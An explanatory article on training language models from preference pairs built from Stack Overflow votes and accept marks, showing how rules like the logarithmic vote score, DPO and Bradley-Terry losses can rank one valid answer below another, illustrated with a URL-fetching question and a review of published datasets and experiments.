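# Learning from preferences when a question has several valid answers

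## Why several answers can be valid, and how preferences train a model

A large language model first learns to predict text from a very large corpus, and later training stages shape how it answers people. One of these stages uses preferences, meaning judgements that one answer to a question is better than another. OpenAI made the approach widely known with *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), in which it used human comparisons between its own models' outputs to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. Many variants have followed. In their survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), Halpern, Micha and colleagues write that these methods still usually rely on comparisons between two answers, because people recognise a good answer far more easily than they can write down in advance what makes one good.

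A comparison between two answers combines judgements of validity and preference. A valid answer solves the problem as asked, whether or not anyone likes it best. A preference is which of the two answers a particular person would rather have. These judgements hardly differ when a question has a single right answer, but programming questions often have more than one. On Stack Overflow, programmers post questions, others post answers and readers vote on them. Yang, He and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLMs through Multi-perspective User Preference Ranking-based Feedback for Programming Question Answering*, looked at 596,613 of the site's questions, mostly about Python, and found that about 45% had two or more answers. Some of those answers are surely wrong, but when two of them work, a label that ranks one above the other doesn't record that both are valid.

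### One question, nine answers

The same paper, which presents a training method called ALMupQA, opens with a drawing of a Stack Overflow page. A user asks "How do I request a URL in Python?", meaning how a program can fetch a web page. The question has nine answers, and the drawing shows the code from three of them.

| Code, as printed | Date of answer | Vote score | Accepted by the asker |
|---|---|---|---|
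| `from urllib.request import urlopen`, then `urlopen(...)` | 29 September 2023 | 745 | no |
| `from urllib`, then `urllib.urlopen(...)` | 9 October 2016 | 586 | yes |
| `import requests`, then `requests.get(...)` | 6 July 2022 | 12 | no |

The dates show that this is an illustration and not a real thread. The question is dated 15 September 2022, but two of the three answers are older, one by almost six years. The 745-vote answer is dated September 2023, although Yang and colleagues collected data only up to August 2023. The code also contains `from urllib`, an incomplete import statement that no version of Python will run. The example reappears in the conference version of the work, *Multi-perspective Preference Alignment of LLMs for Programming-Community Question Answering* (Yang, Hou and colleagues, 2025).

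With that line corrected to `import urllib`, the accepted answer works in Python 2 but fails in Python 3. Both papers call the function "deprecated" in Python 3, which understates the problem because a deprecated function normally still runs. The current documentation for Python's *urllib.request* lists the old `urllib.urlopen` as discontinued. The accepted answer, which has 586 votes, is therefore valid only for readers using Python 2.

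### How two answers can both be valid

In a real thread on almost the same question, Krueger asked Stack Overflow for the quickest way to fetch a web address in Python. The comments begin in March 2009, and a copy from November 2023 has 14 answers.

Some of these answers are interchangeable. Two recommend a library named httplib2 and contain the same line of code. One had 31 votes and the other had 20, a difference the code can't explain.

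Others suit different circumstances. The top answer, at 984 votes, uses `urllib.request`, which comes with Python. The runner-up, at 496, uses Requests, a package the user has to install first. Python's documentation recommends Requests to people who want a higher-level tool, but one commenter pointed out that the built-in module is already available on Amazon's Lambda service. Both answers are valid for the question as Krueger asked it, and which one is better depends on facts about the reader that the question doesn't include.

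Differences of style are harder to identify. An answer with 14 votes opens the address inside a `with` block, a Python construction that closes the connection automatically, while the top answer does everything in one line. One commenter told the author of the 14-vote answer that it added nothing to the existing ones, and another replied that the `with` syntax made it useful. A third comment, under the top answer, says that the one-liner closes its connection promptly in the standard Python interpreter, but that a `with` block is safer in others such as Jython. The choice therefore looks like a matter of taste to most readers, but for a few it depends on which interpreter they use.

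Answers can also be valid at different dates. The top answer gives two versions, one for Python 2 and one for Python 3, and each fails under the other interpreter. Further down, two download scripts in Python 2 syntax had 5 and 6 votes, while a later answer that does little more than adapt them to Python 3 had 3. These counts are small, but the version that still runs has the fewest votes.

### What Stack Overflow records

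MotherDuck's *StackOverflow Data*, a copy of Stack Overflow's public data, has a table of posts with fields for the accepted answer, the score and the creation date. These signals come from different people and mean different things.

The accept mark comes from one person, the asker. According to the FAQ on Meta Stack Exchange, where users discuss how Stack Overflow and its sister sites work, the asker can accept only one answer at a time and can move or remove the mark at any time. Stack Overflow's *OK, Now Define "Answered"* (2008) described the mark as a social convention that completes the exchange between the asker and the answerer. According to Stack Overflow's help page *What does it mean when an answer is "accepted"?*, the mark means that the answer worked for the asker personally. The page adds that some askers never return to accept an answer, and that others leave the mark in place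 after a better answer arrives.

The site has not always been consistent about what an accept mark means. *Accepted answers*, a user's post on Meta Stack Exchange, contrasted the mark's tooltip, which used the words "best answer", with an About page that said the mark did not mean that. Microsoft, which runs a similar site, takes a view closer to the About page's and tells users that other people may prefer different answers depending on their needs. On that reading, an accept mark is decent evidence that an answer was valid for one person at one time. A missing mark is hardly evidence at all, since only one answer to a question can have it.

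The vote score is readers' upvotes minus their downvotes. A reader can upvote any number of answers, so someone who finds both `urllib.request` and Requests useful can upvote both. The scores of 745 and 586 therefore don't come from a direct comparison of the two answers, and nobody knows how many voters read both or how many of those would have picked the first. The site's software supplies the date. An answer can get its mark, score and date without anyone having run the code.

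### From example answers to a reward

The simplest use of such data is supervised fine-tuning: training a model to reproduce given example answers. A language model writes one token (a word or fragment of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Yang and colleagues take the accepted answer as the example and minimise

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \log P(a_j \mid \text{question}, a_1,\dots,a_{j-1}),$$

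where the *a*'s are the answer's *n* tokens. The loss falls as the model makes each token of the accepted answer more probable. The probabilities at each step sum to one, so the tokens that would have begun a different answer lose. In the URL example, training on the `urllib` answer takes probability away from `import requests` without anyone having called the Requests answer bad.

Preference training brings the other answers in. Its unit is the preference pair: two answers to one question and a label for the preferred one. In the standard procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first fine-tune a model on examples, then use pairs to train a reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score *r*. The link between scores and labels is usually the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952:

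$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}.$$

If the `urllib.request` answer has a score of 2.0 and the Requests answer has 1.2 (invented numbers), the difference is 0.8. Since 1/(1 + e^−0.8) is 0.69, the formula predicts that 69% of comparisons will favour `urllib.request`. Scores of −5.0 and −5.8 give the same 69%. The prediction depends only on the difference, so we cannot tell from a Bradley-Terry probability whether both answers are good or both are useless.

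Training adjusts the reward model to make the observed labels more probable. The loss for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the observed winner, here −log 0.69, or 0.37. If a pair appears only once in the data, its loss keeps shrinking as the gap between the two rewards grows, so no finite gap minimizes it. If many people judge the same pair and 60% choose one answer, the best-fitting gap is about 0.41.

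The last stage of RLHF trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, minus a penalty for drifting from the reference model, the copy of the model from before preference training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the objective as

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\,[r(x,y)] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

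Here π is the model being trained, *x* is the question and *y* is an answer. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average logarithm of how many times more probable the model's answers have become than they were under the reference, and it is zero if nothing has changed. The penalty keeps the model near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it discourages the model from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

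How well it does the second job depends on β. The best possible solution of the objective gives each answer a probability proportional to its reference probability times e^(r/β). Suppose the reference model finds the two URL answers equally likely, with scores of 2.0 and 1.2 as before. At β = 1 the trained model divides its choices between them 69 to 31, just as the people did. At β = 0.1 the division is 99.97 to 0.03, and a mild preference has all but removed a valid answer. (Halpern and colleagues write the objective with β inverted, so in their survey a larger β means more drift.)

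### Direct preference optimization

Rafailov and colleagues found a way to skip the separate reward model. They start from that best possible solution and solve it for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

*Z* is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. It is expensive to compute, but it depends only on the question. Two answers to one question share it, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula subtracts one score from the other. What remains is a loss written directly in the language model's own probabilities, with σ for the function 1/(1 + e^−t), *w* for the winner and *l* for the loser:

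$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right).$$

This method is called direct preference optimization (DPO). The 2023 paper that introduced it tested models of up to 6 billion parameters, small by today's standards, and reported that DPO did at least as well as RLHF on sentiment control, summarisation and dialogue. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) repeats the derivation step by step, with the reference model still taking the place of an explicit drift penalty. The derivation also extends from pairs to longer rankings through the Plackett-Luce model.

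Each training step raises the log-probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser. Both changes are scaled by β times a weight between 0 and 1, which is large when the model ranks the pair the wrong way round. At the start of training the model equals its reference, so both ratios are 1 and the weight is 0.5 for every pair. The weight falls slowly, and with β at 0.1 it is still 0.47 after the model has doubled the winner's probability and halved the loser's.

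### The valid answer that loses

Two preference pairs can have the same winner, the `urllib.request` answer, but different losers. In one pair the loser is the Requests answer, which also works. In the other it is `open("https://www.example.com")`, which looks plausible but fails because Python's `open` reads local files. At the first step of DPO, both pairs have a loss of 0.69 and a weight of 0.5, so training pushes down the probability of both losers with the same coefficient. The weights may differ later, but only because the model's own ranking of the answers has changed. The label records only that one answer was better than the other, so neither the DPO loss nor the reward-model loss in RLHF includes whether the loser works.

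Plentiful data can fix some of this, because a valid answer should win a fair share of its comparisons and a wrong one should lose nearly all of them. Halpern and colleagues give a theorem that, with unlimited comparisons and a free choice of scores, Bradley-Terry training ranks answers by how often they beat a randomly drawn rival. Suppose 60% of people prefer `urllib.request` to Requests, and 95% prefer either to the broken `open` line. The `open` line then comes far behind, with an average win rate of 5% against the other two, compared with 67.5% for Requests and 77.5% for `urllib.request`.

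That result needs many judges and some wrong answers among the competing ones. Developers often have neither, or they discard the information. The same survey reports that many prominent systems reduce the judgements on each pair to a single majority label before training, so a 60–40 split looks the same as a 95–5 split. An accept mark records only one person's judgement to begin with. The usual statistical interpretation also treats disagreement as noise around one shared truth. But a Python 2 user and a Python 3 user who choose different answers to the URL question can both be right, because they need code for different versions of the language.

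Reward models might still learn to tell valid answers from wrong ones by generalising across many questions, and *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests this. Most of its 1,865 test items have one correct answer and three wrong ones, but 102 items, under the heading Ties, have several correct answers. For example, "Name a color of the rainbow" has seven. To do well, a reward model must score every correct answer above every wrong one, and the gap between correct and wrong answers must exceed the spread among the correct ones. The leading models in the paper's results table scored between 67.2 and 90.6 out of 100. So reward models can learn a good deal about validity that no single label contains. However, the researchers wrote these questions by hand, with help from AI models, and kept them simple, so the result may not extend to harder cases such as a choice between two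 Python libraries.

*On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) had already proposed a version of DPO for pairs without a winner. The one-winner format is still common. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), for example, dropped the Ties items from its evaluation because they did not fit its setting. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) describes PPE Correctness, a benchmark that has 32 model responses to each of 2,555 prompts, some of them from the Python programming set MBPP-Plus. It marks each response as correct or not instead of choosing a winner, so two programs that both work get the same mark.

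## How votes and accept marks become training data

Stack Overflow records votes and accept marks but not preference pairs, so developers need a rule for turning those records into preferred and rejected answers. The rule also determines which answers are left out of the training data. The rules developers have published since 2021 give different results for the URL example, where the `urllib.request` answer has 745 votes and the accepted `urllib` answer has 586.

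### Votes on a logarithmic scale

An early rule, which later work has borrowed, comes from the AI company Anthropic. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, worked from the public data of Stack Exchange, the network of sites to which Stack Overflow belongs. They gave each answer a score *s*:

$$s = \begin{cases} \operatorname{round}\big(\log_2(1+v)\big) + a & \text{if } v \ge 0,\\ -1 & \text{if } v < 0. \end{cases}$$

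The paper calls *v* "upvotes", but it also allows for negative values, so *v* must be the vote score. The value of *a* is 1 for the accepted answer and 0 for any other, and the rounding is to the nearest whole number. The researchers drew two answers with different scores from each question and skipped questions that had no such pair. This gave them 5.8 million pairs for training and 59,000 for testing.

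The paper doesn't justify the formula, but its effects follow from the arithmetic. Because of the logarithm, an answer needs roughly twice as many votes to gain one point. The accept mark therefore has about the same effect as doubling an answer's votes in any thread, whereas adding one point to a raw count of 745 would barely matter. Rounding gives answers with similar vote counts the same score, so many of them never become pairs. The fixed −1 covers negative vote scores, for which the logarithm is undefined, and ranks every answer with more downvotes than upvotes below all the others.

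In the URL example, log₂(746) for one answer is 9.54, which rounds to 10. For the accepted answer, log₂(587) is 9.20, which rounds to 9, and the accept mark raises the score to 10. The two answers tie, so they can't form a pair. The Requests answer, with 12 votes, scores 4 and would be the less preferred answer in a pair with either of them.

The tie is an accident of rounding, though it seems a fair result for two answers that each helped somebody. With 723 votes instead of 745, the `urllib.request` answer would have scored 9 and lost. It would have needed 1,448 to win. Rounding can also separate answers with identical code. In Krueger's thread, the two such httplib2 answers had 31 and 20 votes. If neither was accepted, they score 5 and 4, and one can become the winner of a preference pair and the other its loser.

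This procedure leaves most answers unused. The nine URL answers make 36 possible pairs, but Askell and colleagues drew only one pair per question, so training would omit seven of the nine.

The researchers used these pairs in an intermediate stage, before training a reward model on a smaller set of more expensive human judgements. They split each pair into two comparisons, which teach the reward model to score the winning answer higher with the tag "GOOD" than with "BAD", and the losing answer higher with "BAD" than with "GOOD". This labels the losing answer as bad, not just as less preferred. If the draw had matched `urllib.request` with Requests, the Requests answer would have gone into training as bad, although it works.

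This version nevertheless helped more than the ordinary pairs. After further training on 500 pairs from a new task, accuracy was on average 5 percentage points higher with the split than without it, and after 5,000 pairs the gap was 2 points. Askell and colleagues suggest that a detailed ranking learned from one source hinders learning when the next task ranks things differently. Their new tasks were summaries, common-sense completions and ethical judgements, so they did not test whether the tags had made the model worse at recognising working code.

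### Any difference in votes

Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data sets, published a larger collection called the H4 Stack Exchange preferences set. It contains over 10 million instructions, according to *Using LLaMA models with TRL*, Hugging Face's guide to its training software. The answers come with their upvotes and a label for the accepted one, according to *StackLlama* (Beeching, Belkada and colleagues, 2023), which describes a model trained on the data.

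The pairs are in a derived set, Hugging Face's *StackExchange Paired*, which has between 10 million and 100 million of them. Its makers converted the posts to plain formatted text, matched each answer with lower-rated answers to the same question, and kept a random sample of at most ten pairs per question. *StackLlama* explains that the cap is there because some questions have dozens of answers, and the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of answers. Krueger's thread, with 14 answers, would supply up to 91 pairs without the cap.

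Hugging Face trained the reward model on 100,000 pairs and held out another 50,000 for testing. The guide infers the preferred answer from the score and uses the Bradley-Terry loss, which has no term for the size of the gap between scores. If the score is the plain vote count, the `urllib.request` answer beats the accepted one, 745 to 586, and the accept mark has no effect. Under the same rule, the accepted answer beats the Requests answer, 586 to 12, so that pair trains the reward model to prefer code that fails in Python 3 to code that works. *StackExchange Paired* says only that one answer "was rated better", which could also mean a score that includes a bonus for the accepted answer.

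Researchers disagree about whether narrow wins belong in the data at all. *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering* (2023) drew on 905,000 Stack Exchange posts and required each to have a pair of answers in which one had at least 30% more upvotes than the other. The URL thread would qualify because of its 12-vote answer, but its top two answers fall just short of the margin, since 745 votes is only 27% more than 586.

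By contrast, *WorldPM* (2025) accepted any two replies with different vote scores as a pair. Its researchers worried that a reply with two upvotes might not differ from a reply with one, so they grouped the pairs by the size of the gap and compared the results. They concluded that the gap made no difference to performance. This supports using pairs with small gaps as extra data for predicting what voters prefer, but it doesn't show that the reply with one fewer vote was a worse solution.

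### Only when the later answer wins

Ethayarajh, Zhang and colleagues built the Stanford Human Preferences Dataset (SHP, 2023) from Reddit, where users vote on comments much as they do on Stack Overflow answers. In each of its 385,563 pairs of comments, the preferred comment has the higher score even though it was posted later. An earlier comment has had more time to collect votes, so its lead may have nothing to do with its content, but extra time can't explain a later comment's lead.

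The list of conditions on the data set's page requires the preferred comment to have come "no later than" the other, which is the reverse of the introduction's rule. The introduction is almost certainly right, because one data field gives the number of seconds by which the preferred comment came after the other, and its value is never negative. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), which used SHP, also describes the preferred comment as the one that had more votes and had been visible for no longer than the other.

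In *Any Discussion in the original paper*, a thread on the data set's Hugging Face page, Ethayarajh explained how the team arrived at the rule. They first counted any higher-scoring comment as preferred, then measured the usable information in the pairs, meaning how much a given kind of model can learn from the text about which comment is preferred. It was zero for both T5 and a version of GPT-3. In the pairs that were easiest for the models, the higher-scoring comment had always been posted later, so the team kept only pairs of that kind. After this and some other filtering, SHP had about as much usable information as Anthropic's helpfulness data, in which people had compared pairs of machine-written replies.

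The zero result may not hold everywhere. Askell and colleagues also made 1.1 million Reddit pairs without a time condition, and training on them improved later results, but only when the model also learned to imitate the winning comment. Training on the preferences alone was usually worse than skipping the stage. *WorldPM* got useful pairs from Stack Exchange without a time rule, so the problem could be worse on Reddit than on sites where answers stay in use for years.

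SHP's other filters serve several purposes:

- The team chose 18 well-known forums, each with at least 100,000 subscribers, where people ask questions and value helpful replies. They wanted replies with some objective basis, so they favoured forums like askscience over ones like AskAmericans. None of the 18 is about programming.
- Posts had to be text, unedited, suitable for all ages and from before 2023. The team left out comments by moderators, deleted users and the person who had asked.
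- A post needed a score of at least 10 and each comment a score of at least 2. Reddit starts every comment at 1, so even the losing comment had more upvotes than downvotes.
- The team collected at most 50 comments per post, because a few very long discussions would otherwise have dominated the data.

The minimum score probably removes many useless comments, but a comment can meet it without answering the question. In the example on the data set's page, a user asks how to separate raspberries into individual seeds. One comment suggests an enzyme that breaks down plant tissue. The other is about how raspberry stains on a dress will fade. SHP records the text, score and time of both comments and labels the preferred one, but it has no field for whether either solves the problem.

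SHP's makers also recommend training on pairs with a wide score gap. In their test on cooking questions, they trained only on pairs in which one score was at least twice the other, with at most five pairs per post. Accuracy rose on test pairs with a score ratio below 3.5, and the team saw no real loss elsewhere. In another thread, *Is sorting method considered during data collection?*, one of them explained that a larger gap makes it less likely that noise in the voting has reversed the preference. This contradicts *WorldPM*, but the comparison isn't clean because the sites and models differ.

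Stanford and *WorldPM* also give conflicting advice on mixing topics. Stanford warns that a model trained on cooking preferences will do poorly on an unrelated forum, such as one about cars. *WorldPM* trained a separate model on each section of Stack Exchange, tested it on all the others, and concluded that preferences hardly depend on the subject. Stanford NLP's *SHP-2*, the successor to SHP, has folders for both Reddit and Stack Exchange and contains between 1 million and 10 million examples.

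### The URL example under five rules

*Reinforcement learning for question answering in programming domain using public community scoring* (Gorbatovski and Kovalchuk, 2024) uses another version of the logarithmic rule. It cites Askell and colleagues for the formula, but the brackets in its algorithm indicate rounding up instead of to the nearest whole number. Any count from 512 to 1,023 votes then scores 10, so the two leading URL answers tie on votes. The accept mark adds one point, and the accepted answer wins 11 to 10.

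The table applies all five rules to the numbers in Yang and colleagues' drawing. The time rule uses only the order of the dates.

| Rule for a pair | `urllib.request` (745) against accepted `urllib` (586) | Accepted `urllib` (586) against Requests (12) |
|---|---|---|
| Any difference in votes (*WorldPM*) | `urllib.request` wins | `urllib` wins |
| 30% more upvotes (*Axiomatic Preference Modeling*) | margin too small | `urllib` wins |
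| Logarithm, nearest whole number (Askell and colleagues) | tie, 10 to 10 | `urllib` wins, 10 to 4 |
| Logarithm, rounded up (Gorbatovski and Kovalchuk) | `urllib` wins, 11 to 10 | `urllib` wins, 11 to 4 |
| Later answer has more votes (SHP) | `urllib.request` wins | no pair |

The rules agree more in the right-hand column, but the result is worse. Four of the five produce a pair that ranks the Python 2 answer above the Requests answer, although only the Requests answer works for someone using Python 3. The SHP rule drops this pair because the Requests answer is newer and has fewer votes, and its later posting could explain the lower count. The rule would also have dropped the pair if the newer answer had been the broken one.

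The accept bonus does harm in this example because it rewards an answer that worked for the asker but has since stopped working for most people. The bonus could help in a thread where the asker had tested the code and the voters had not. Rounding up isn't always the worse choice either. The two httplib2 answers contain identical code, and rounding up gives both a score of 5, so it wouldn't rank one above the other.

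### An experiment with two kinds of reward

Gorbatovski and Kovalchuk ran the full RLHF procedure on the data. They used the 125-million-parameter version of GPT Neo, an open language model from 2021. It was very small even in 2024, but they chose it because they had only two graphics processors, which had to hold three models at once during the last stage of training.

Their questions came from Stack Overflow, had the "python" tag and were about using a programming interface. The researchers dropped questions and answers containing images, links or code, which left 6,946 entries for training and 1,000 for validation. They excluded code because they knew of no established way to measure the quality of generated code. The experiment therefore covers only answers written entirely in prose, and every answer in the URL example would have been excluded. Yang and colleagues later discarded answers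 that had no code block.

Gorbatovski and Kovalchuk built two reward models, one of which learned to predict what they call regression scores. To compute these scores, they divided each answer's votes by the number of answers to its question, to correct for the question's age and popularity. They then capped extreme values and rescaled the results to between −1 and 1. On the URL question, which has nine answers, 745 votes become 82.8 and 586 become 65.1, and both would almost certainly be capped and end up at 1. The scores include no bonus for accepted answers and don't require one answer to rank below another, so two popular answers can both receive the top score.

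Only the contrastive scores are rounded up. For contrastive training, the researchers compared each answer with the best one for the same question and trained the reward model with the Bradley-Terry loss. After filtering, 3,076 questions had more than one answer, but the comparison produced only 1,804 pairs. The researchers don't explain why there are fewer pairs than questions, but tied scores would account for it.

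Because so many questions had only one answer, the researchers had their fine-tuned model write 6,872 more answers. They report that most of these were uninformative or wrong. For the regression data, they gave each generated answer a random score close to −0.5. For the contrastive data, they added the generated answers to the 1,804 human pairs, evidently as the rejected answers, with human answers preferred.

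### What 95% accuracy measures

The regression model reached 93% accuracy on validation data and the contrastive model 95%. Stanford expects only 72 to 73% on SHP from a model about 24 times the size of GPT Neo 125M. The gap probably comes from the quality of the less preferred answers. In SHP, readers gave both comments some approval, while most of the contrastive data seems to have paired a human answer with the output of a very weak model.

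The reward model's 95% score on the validation data doesn't establish that it could rank two human answers, because the paper gives neither the mix of pairs in that data nor a separate figure for human pairs. If each generated answer supplied one pair, such pairs made up 79% of the contrastive data. With the same mix in the validation data, a model that always identified the generated answer and guessed at random between two human ones would score about 90%. To reach 95%, it would have to be right on 76% of the human pairs, which would be respectable. But if 90% of the validation pairs included a generated answer, a model that guessed at random on the human pairs would score 95% without having learned anything about which human answer people prefer.

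The 93% accuracy is even less informative about preferences, because the researchers counted a prediction as correct if it had the right sign. Generated answers have targets around −0.5, and human answers with upvotes have positive targets. A model could therefore be marked correct on an answer with 745 votes and an answer with 12 by predicting any positive number for each. It could score well by distinguishing human writing from a small model's output, whether or not the human answers solved anything.

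This makes the losers different from those in the earlier data sets. Bad generated answers are probably invalid, so training against them is less likely to lower the probability of a valid one. A few of the 6,872 may have been correct, but the procedure treated them like the rest.

### Results

In the final stage of RLHF, training was stable with the regression reward model. It never converged with the contrastive reward model, which had scored 95%, and the language model began to repeat words and write incoherent sentences.

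Gorbatovski and Kovalchuk don't give a cause, but it may be the scale of the rewards. In their evaluation, contrastive rewards had a standard deviation of about 1, compared with about 0.1 for regression rewards. At the same settings, a reward that varies ten times as much has far more weight relative to the drift penalty, although the training software adjusted the penalty during training.

All the RLHF results therefore come from the regression reward. Each model generated ten answers to each validation question. The researchers compared these with the human answers using SacreBLEU and ROUGE, which count shared words and phrases, and BERTScore, which compares texts using a language model's internal representations. Each cell below gives the average score over the ten answers, then the best score.

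| Model | SacreBLEU | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | BERTScore | Regression reward | Contrastive reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125M, untrained on the data | 0.0433 / 0.0724 | 0.1816 / 0.2623 | 0.0233 / 0.0549 | 0.9420 / 0.9517 | −0.1479 / 0.2746 | −1.0124 / 2.6521 |
| 125M, fine-tuned | 0.0484 / 0.0875 | 0.1903 / 0.2897 | 0.0237 / 0.0614 | 0.9483 / 0.9578 | 0.1257 / 0.3754 | −0.0173 / 2.8612 |
| 125M, fine-tuned, then RLHF | 0.0489 / 0.0901 | 0.1884 / 0.2903 | 0.0230 / 0.0625 | 0.9493 / 0.9586 | 0.1869 / 0.3711 | 0.3955 / 2.8187 |
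| 2.7B, untrained on the data | 0.0455 / 0.0744 | 0.1906 / 0.2704 | 0.0275 / 0.0607 | 0.9417 / 0.9513 | −0.1123 / 0.3201 | −0.0365 / 3.6581 |

Most of the improvement in similarity to human answers came from supervised fine-tuning. RLHF then raised the average SacreBLEU by 0.0005 and BERTScore by 0.001, while both ROUGE averages fell slightly. The paper describes the small model's gains as comparable to the 2.7-billion-parameter version, but the larger model was not fine-tuned on Stack Overflow. The small model already matched the larger one on average ROUGE-1 and exceeded it on SacreBLEU before RLHF.

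The average rewards rose more clearly. The increase in the regression reward is unsurprising, since the model was trained to maximise it. The contrastive reward, which the model was not trained on, also rose, from −0.02 to 0.40. This is some independent support for RLHF, but both reward models had learned from the same generated answers, and a model could raise both rewards by writing less like it did before RLHF.

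The best-of-ten rewards fell slightly, from 0.3754 to 0.3711 on the regression reward and from 2.8612 to 2.8187 on the contrastive one. The average rose but the best attempt didn't improve, as one would expect if RLHF had made the ten answers more alike. But the differences are tiny, and the researchers didn't measure variety directly.

### The check on 100 questions

Gorbatovski and Kovalchuk themselves read the generated answers to 100 random questions and marked each answer as useful or not for solving the problem. Only this part of the experiment comes close to judging validity, and any number of answers to the same question could be marked useful.

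They used the marks to test the metrics. For each question, they sorted the ten answers by a metric and divided 1 by the position of the first useful answer, which gives 1 if that answer is first and 0.25 if it is fourth. The average over all questions is the mean reciprocal rank, which is high when a metric ranks useful answers near the top. Each row of the table shows one model's answers, and each column shows one way of sorting them.

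| Model | SacreBLEU | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | BERTScore | Regression reward | Contrastive reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained 125M | 0.4107 | 0.4792 | 0.4011 | 0.2913 | 0.4015 | 0.4302 |
| Fine-tuned | 0.3709 | 0.4532 | 0.4453 | 0.3403 | 0.3867 | 0.3787 |
| RLHF | 0.3262 | 0.4091 | 0.4220 | 0.3300 | 0.4296 | 0.3527 |

The regression reward scored highest only on answers from the RLHF model, where it led ROUGE-2 by 0.0076. With 100 questions, moving one useful answer from second place to first changes the average by 0.005, so this lead is very small. On the other two models' answers, ROUGE-1 was better than either reward model at finding useful answers. A reward model trained on Stack Overflow votes therefore had no dependable advantage over counting shared words, which itself has serious faults when a question has several valid answers.

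The table can't show whether RLHF produced more useful answers. A model's row depends both on how many of its answers were useful and on how well each metric sorted them, and the paper doesn't report the share of useful answers for each model.

When the researchers compared how the different measures ranked the generated answers, the two reward models' rankings had almost no correlation with each other. Both models started from the same fine-tuned model and the same Stack Overflow votes, but one learned a number for each answer and the other learned from pairs that included the accept bonus.

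## What a vote count measures besides quality

Every rule for turning votes into preference pairs assumes that the answer with more votes is usually better. Researchers have tested this with millions of votes from Stack Overflow and its sister sites, and found that votes also depend on factors unrelated to an answer's text, such as its place on the page.

### How far askers and voters agree

Burghardt, Alsina and colleagues (2016), in *The Myopia of Crowds*, analysed 23 million votes from 250 Stack Exchange communities, covering 2009 to September 2014. An answer's score correlated only weakly with its acceptance (0.1 to 0.2). The two may agree more closely within a single thread, because a popular question brings votes to all its answers, while an obscure one brings few even to the accepted answer.

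We can't tell from a correlation how often the accepted answer has fewer votes than a rival. In March 2014, Meta Stack Exchange users discussed a proposal called *Sometimes show highest answer before accepted answer?*, and one moderator guessed that a version of it would swap the top two answers on about 1% of questions. That version seems to have required a clear lead in votes, so the figure leaves out accepted answers that trailed narrowly. Another moderator was tired of requests to delete or uncheck wrong or outdated accepted answers that appeared above higher-voted ones.

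The two signals aren't independent either. In the 2016 data, voters favoured the eventually accepted answer before the asker marked it, and favoured it more strongly afterwards, especially in threads with many answers. The mark doesn't change the answer's text, so voters may be using it as a shortcut, although late voters may also just be less careful. *The Influence of Code Comments on the Perceived Helpfulness of Stack Overflow* (2025) describes a similar 2015 result from Gantayat and others, who found that after an answer was accepted, the community voted for it over alternatives that had previously had as many votes or more.

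Training a model on both votes and acceptance therefore pushes it towards the asker's choice twice. The logarithmic rule of Askell and colleagues adds a point for acceptance to a vote score that the acceptance may already have raised. The public data include the time of each vote, so a developer could count only votes cast before the acceptance, but this would discard many votes on long-lived threads.

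Askers also seem to rely on shortcuts more than voters do. In the 2016 regressions, the strongest predictors of a choice were the answer's position on the page and its share of all the words in the thread, and both mattered more for askers. Absolute word count had a slightly negative effect, so readers may be noticing whichever answer takes up the most screen space. In one data set used by *Gender Disparities in StackOverflow's Community-Based Question Answering* (2026), the accepted answer was the longest 63% of the time, and accepted answers averaged 1,160 characters, compared with 754 for the others. Longer answers may be more complete, but a model trained on accept marks can also learn to write more than the problem needs. Pairing answers of similar length would reduce that risk.

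### The top of the page

Stack Exchange has traditionally listed answers by score, so votes raise an answer's position. To test whether a higher position itself leads to more votes, researchers need answers whose position changes while their score stays the same. *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems* (Burghardt, Hogg and Lerman, 2019) uses tied answers, which the network listed from oldest to newest until August 2009 and in random order after that. The researchers compared votes on pairs of tied answers on Stack Overflow before and after the change, leaving out threads that already had an accepted answer.

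The older answer was up to 30% more likely to get the vote when it always came first than when the order was random. In threads with 15 answers, it won about 45% of the votes between the two when it came first and about 35% when the order was random. The random figure averages both orders, so the researchers infer that it would win about 25% when it came second. In Bradley-Terry terms, moving from 25% to 45% changes the gap between the two rewards by 0.9, even though the text of the answers is the same. That change is larger than the 0.8 gap in the earlier invented example of `urllib.request` and Requests.

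The same researchers also paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small online jobs, to pick the most correct answers to questions about English. The page listed the answers in an arbitrary order and showed some workers made-up scores. With two answers and no scores, workers preferred the second one, which the researchers couldn't explain. With eight answers and made-up scores, the top four answers got 68% of the choices. Real votes on the network's non-technical sites followed a very similar pattern, even though those sites ranked answers by earlier votes. When there were eight answers, real voters favoured the top one more than the workers did, so quality may still account for part of its lead.

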